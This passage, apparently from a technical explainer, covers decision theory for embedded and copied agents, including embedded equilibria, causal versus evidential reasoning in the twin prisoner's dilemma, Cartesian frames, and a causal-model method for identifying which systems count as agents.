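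Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share a rule for what one agent's deviation would indicate about the others. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium if the rule is that a deviation indicates nothing, and so is mutual cooperation between twins if the rule is that they always act alike.

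The proofs need two conditions. An agent's beliefs have a *grain of truth* if they give some weight to the universe it actually inhabits, including its own policy and everyone else's. They have a *grain of uncertainty* if the agent never completely rules out any of its own actions. Under both conditions, the agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium:

| Setting | Further condition | What the agents approach |
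|---|---|---|
| Repeated game in which everyone sees every action | none | a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| The same | all agents start with the same beliefs | an embedded equilibrium |
| Partial observation and unknown rewards | none | a subjective embedded equilibrium in which the agents' private histories may be correlated |

The grain of truth is hard to achieve. Suppose agent 1's best policy isn't among agent 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and may change agent 2's best policy, which agent 1 then has to add, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of universes that contains every computable universe and universes inhabited by agents that reason with this same set. One of their two constructions extends an earlier device, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the oracle and randomises where a definite answer would create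 a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant had objected that agents based on such oracles need unlimited processing power. The construction therefore deals with the circularity but doesn't make it easier to describe an agent that is smaller than its world.

The result also predicts very little in the last row of the table, which is closest to a POSG. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, so it never departs from it and never finds out that it is wrong. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents in this setting.

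Even for the twins, cooperation depends on what each agent believes the other would do if it defected itself. In equilibrium both cooperate with certainty, so the probability that one defects *given that the other defects* is 0 divided by 0. Meulemans and colleagues define this probability as a limit, in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε, both defect with probability ε, and ε goes to 0. However small ε is, a defector then always meets another defector, so defecting is worth only 1. If ε is instead the probability that one agent defects alone, a defector always meets a cooperator, and defecting is worth 5 in the original dilemma. Both sets of beliefs fit a history of unbroken cooperation equally well.

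### What would a different choice change?

Classical game theory can describe the twins without a new kind of equilibrium. If one designer writes the program that both copies run, the game has a single decision-maker, who chooses p and should set it to 1. This is the right model for a company that deploys thousands of copies of an agent. The model doesn't show that a copy would be right to cooperate if it could choose for itself.

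Another standard device, a shared signal like the coin that let two nodes take turns on the channel, can't produce cooperation here. Whatever the signal recommends, if the other agent then cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium as well as the only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues trace the difference between correlated and embedded equilibria to what a deviating agent expects. An agent that ignores its recommendation in a correlated equilibrium still expects the others to behave as before, whereas in an embedded equilibrium it may expect them to deviate with it.

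*Causal decision theory* defends the classical assumption by evaluating an action only by what it would cause. The twins choose at the same moment in separate rooms, so neither choice affects the other. Each agent should therefore hold fixed the probability q that its twin cooperates while comparing its own options, and defecting has the higher expected payoff whatever q is. For example, if both twins cooperate, each earns 3, but either could have earned 5 by defecting alone.

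*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the payoff an agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. A twin should expect 3 if it learns that it has cooperated and 1 if it learns that it has defected. No twin earns the payoff of 5, because that would require the two copies to choose differently.

Both theories agree that the twins will match and that neither twin influences the other. They disagree about whether q may depend on the agent's own choice without a causal link. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side for embedded agents. They accept causal reasoning for an agent that intervenes in a system from outside. But they argue that an embedded agent's decision is itself an event in the world, and that ignoring what it indicates about similar agents discards information.

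That argument is stronger for prediction than for choice, because evidence can mislead an agent about its options. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent knows that it almost always takes the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right is therefore evidence of damage, which would have many other bad effects. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, since going right wouldn't cause any damage. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could make a similar mistake by treating any deviation from a policy as a sign that they live in a universe with low rewards.

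Under a third proposal, *functional decision theory*, each twin considers what would follow if the calculation they both perform had a different result. This theory also recommends cooperation, but it relies on what would happen if a fixed program returned something it doesn't return, and nobody has yet given a satisfactory mathematical definition of that.

A modeller can predict what two copies will do by running them, without settling this dispute. The theories matter when the modeller has to say what the agents *ought* to do, or assumes that they will act that way.

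### Where does one agent end and another begin?

Whether the twins are two agents or one also depends on how the modeller chooses N, the set of agents. N must be chosen before the tuple can be written down, and often more than one choice fits the same system.

A team can count as a single agent if its members share a reward and can exchange everything they observe and do, without penalty or delay. They then share one belief about the state, which a single joint policy can map to a joint action. The belief update of Huang and colleagues also works as written, because every member knows the joint action. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* points out that a decentralised team and a centrally planned one can have the same underlying model. Only their histories and policies differ, so the states, actions and rewards alone don't show how many decision-makers there are.

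Each condition matters. Because two prisoners don't share a reward, each still does better by defecting, however much they talk, unless they can make a binding agreement. If messages carry a penalty or arrive late, a planner that ignores this will overestimate how well the team will do. Members who work out the joint plan separately also need a common rule for breaking ties, as the observers did when "always L" and "always R" were equally good.

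Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, introduced in 2020, treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many possible ways to divide the same set of worlds. A frame is a table whose rows are the ways the agent could be, whose columns are the ways its environment could be, and whose cells contain the resulting worlds. If the agent is one twin, the table has two rows and two columns, with a different outcome of the dilemma in each cell. If the agent is the pair, and both twins must act alike, the table has two rows and one column, and the worlds in which only one twin defects don't appear. The frames make these two views precise enough to compare, but they don't determine which is right.

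An experiment might show which systems are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In the simplest example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the opposite way with probability 0.25. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The mouse's move is a decision because the mouse starts going left if a researcher makes the cheese usually appear on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, or if the ice usually reverses its steps.

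The researcher can then find out what the decision is for. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting its decision to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means and the cheese was the goal. Kenton and colleagues use these tests in an algorithm that labels every variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither, and groups decisions with the goals they serve. They prove that it recovers the correct agents under five assumptions. These are demanding because the researcher must be able to change how any variable depends on its causes, and every agent must respond optimally each time, which teams of language models fail to do when they overlook messages they have already received.

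The results also depend on how much of the system the researcher includes. An existing thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if heaters worked that way. By this definition, the thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay fixed after training. A language model that changes its plan when told in its prompt that two buttons have swapped functions would seem to meet the definition without retraining.

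The number of agents also depends on the model's level of detail. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the best prediction. The algorithm finds two agents, since the actor pursues high predictions and the critic pursues accurate ones. A coarser model that leaves out the critic contains one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, when the actor and critic together do.

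Under the grouping rule, the algorithm would label the three observers a single agent because their picks all serve one reward, even if they have no links and can't tell one another what they see. If the modeller instead records three rewards that are always equal but that a researcher could change separately, the algorithm would find three agents.
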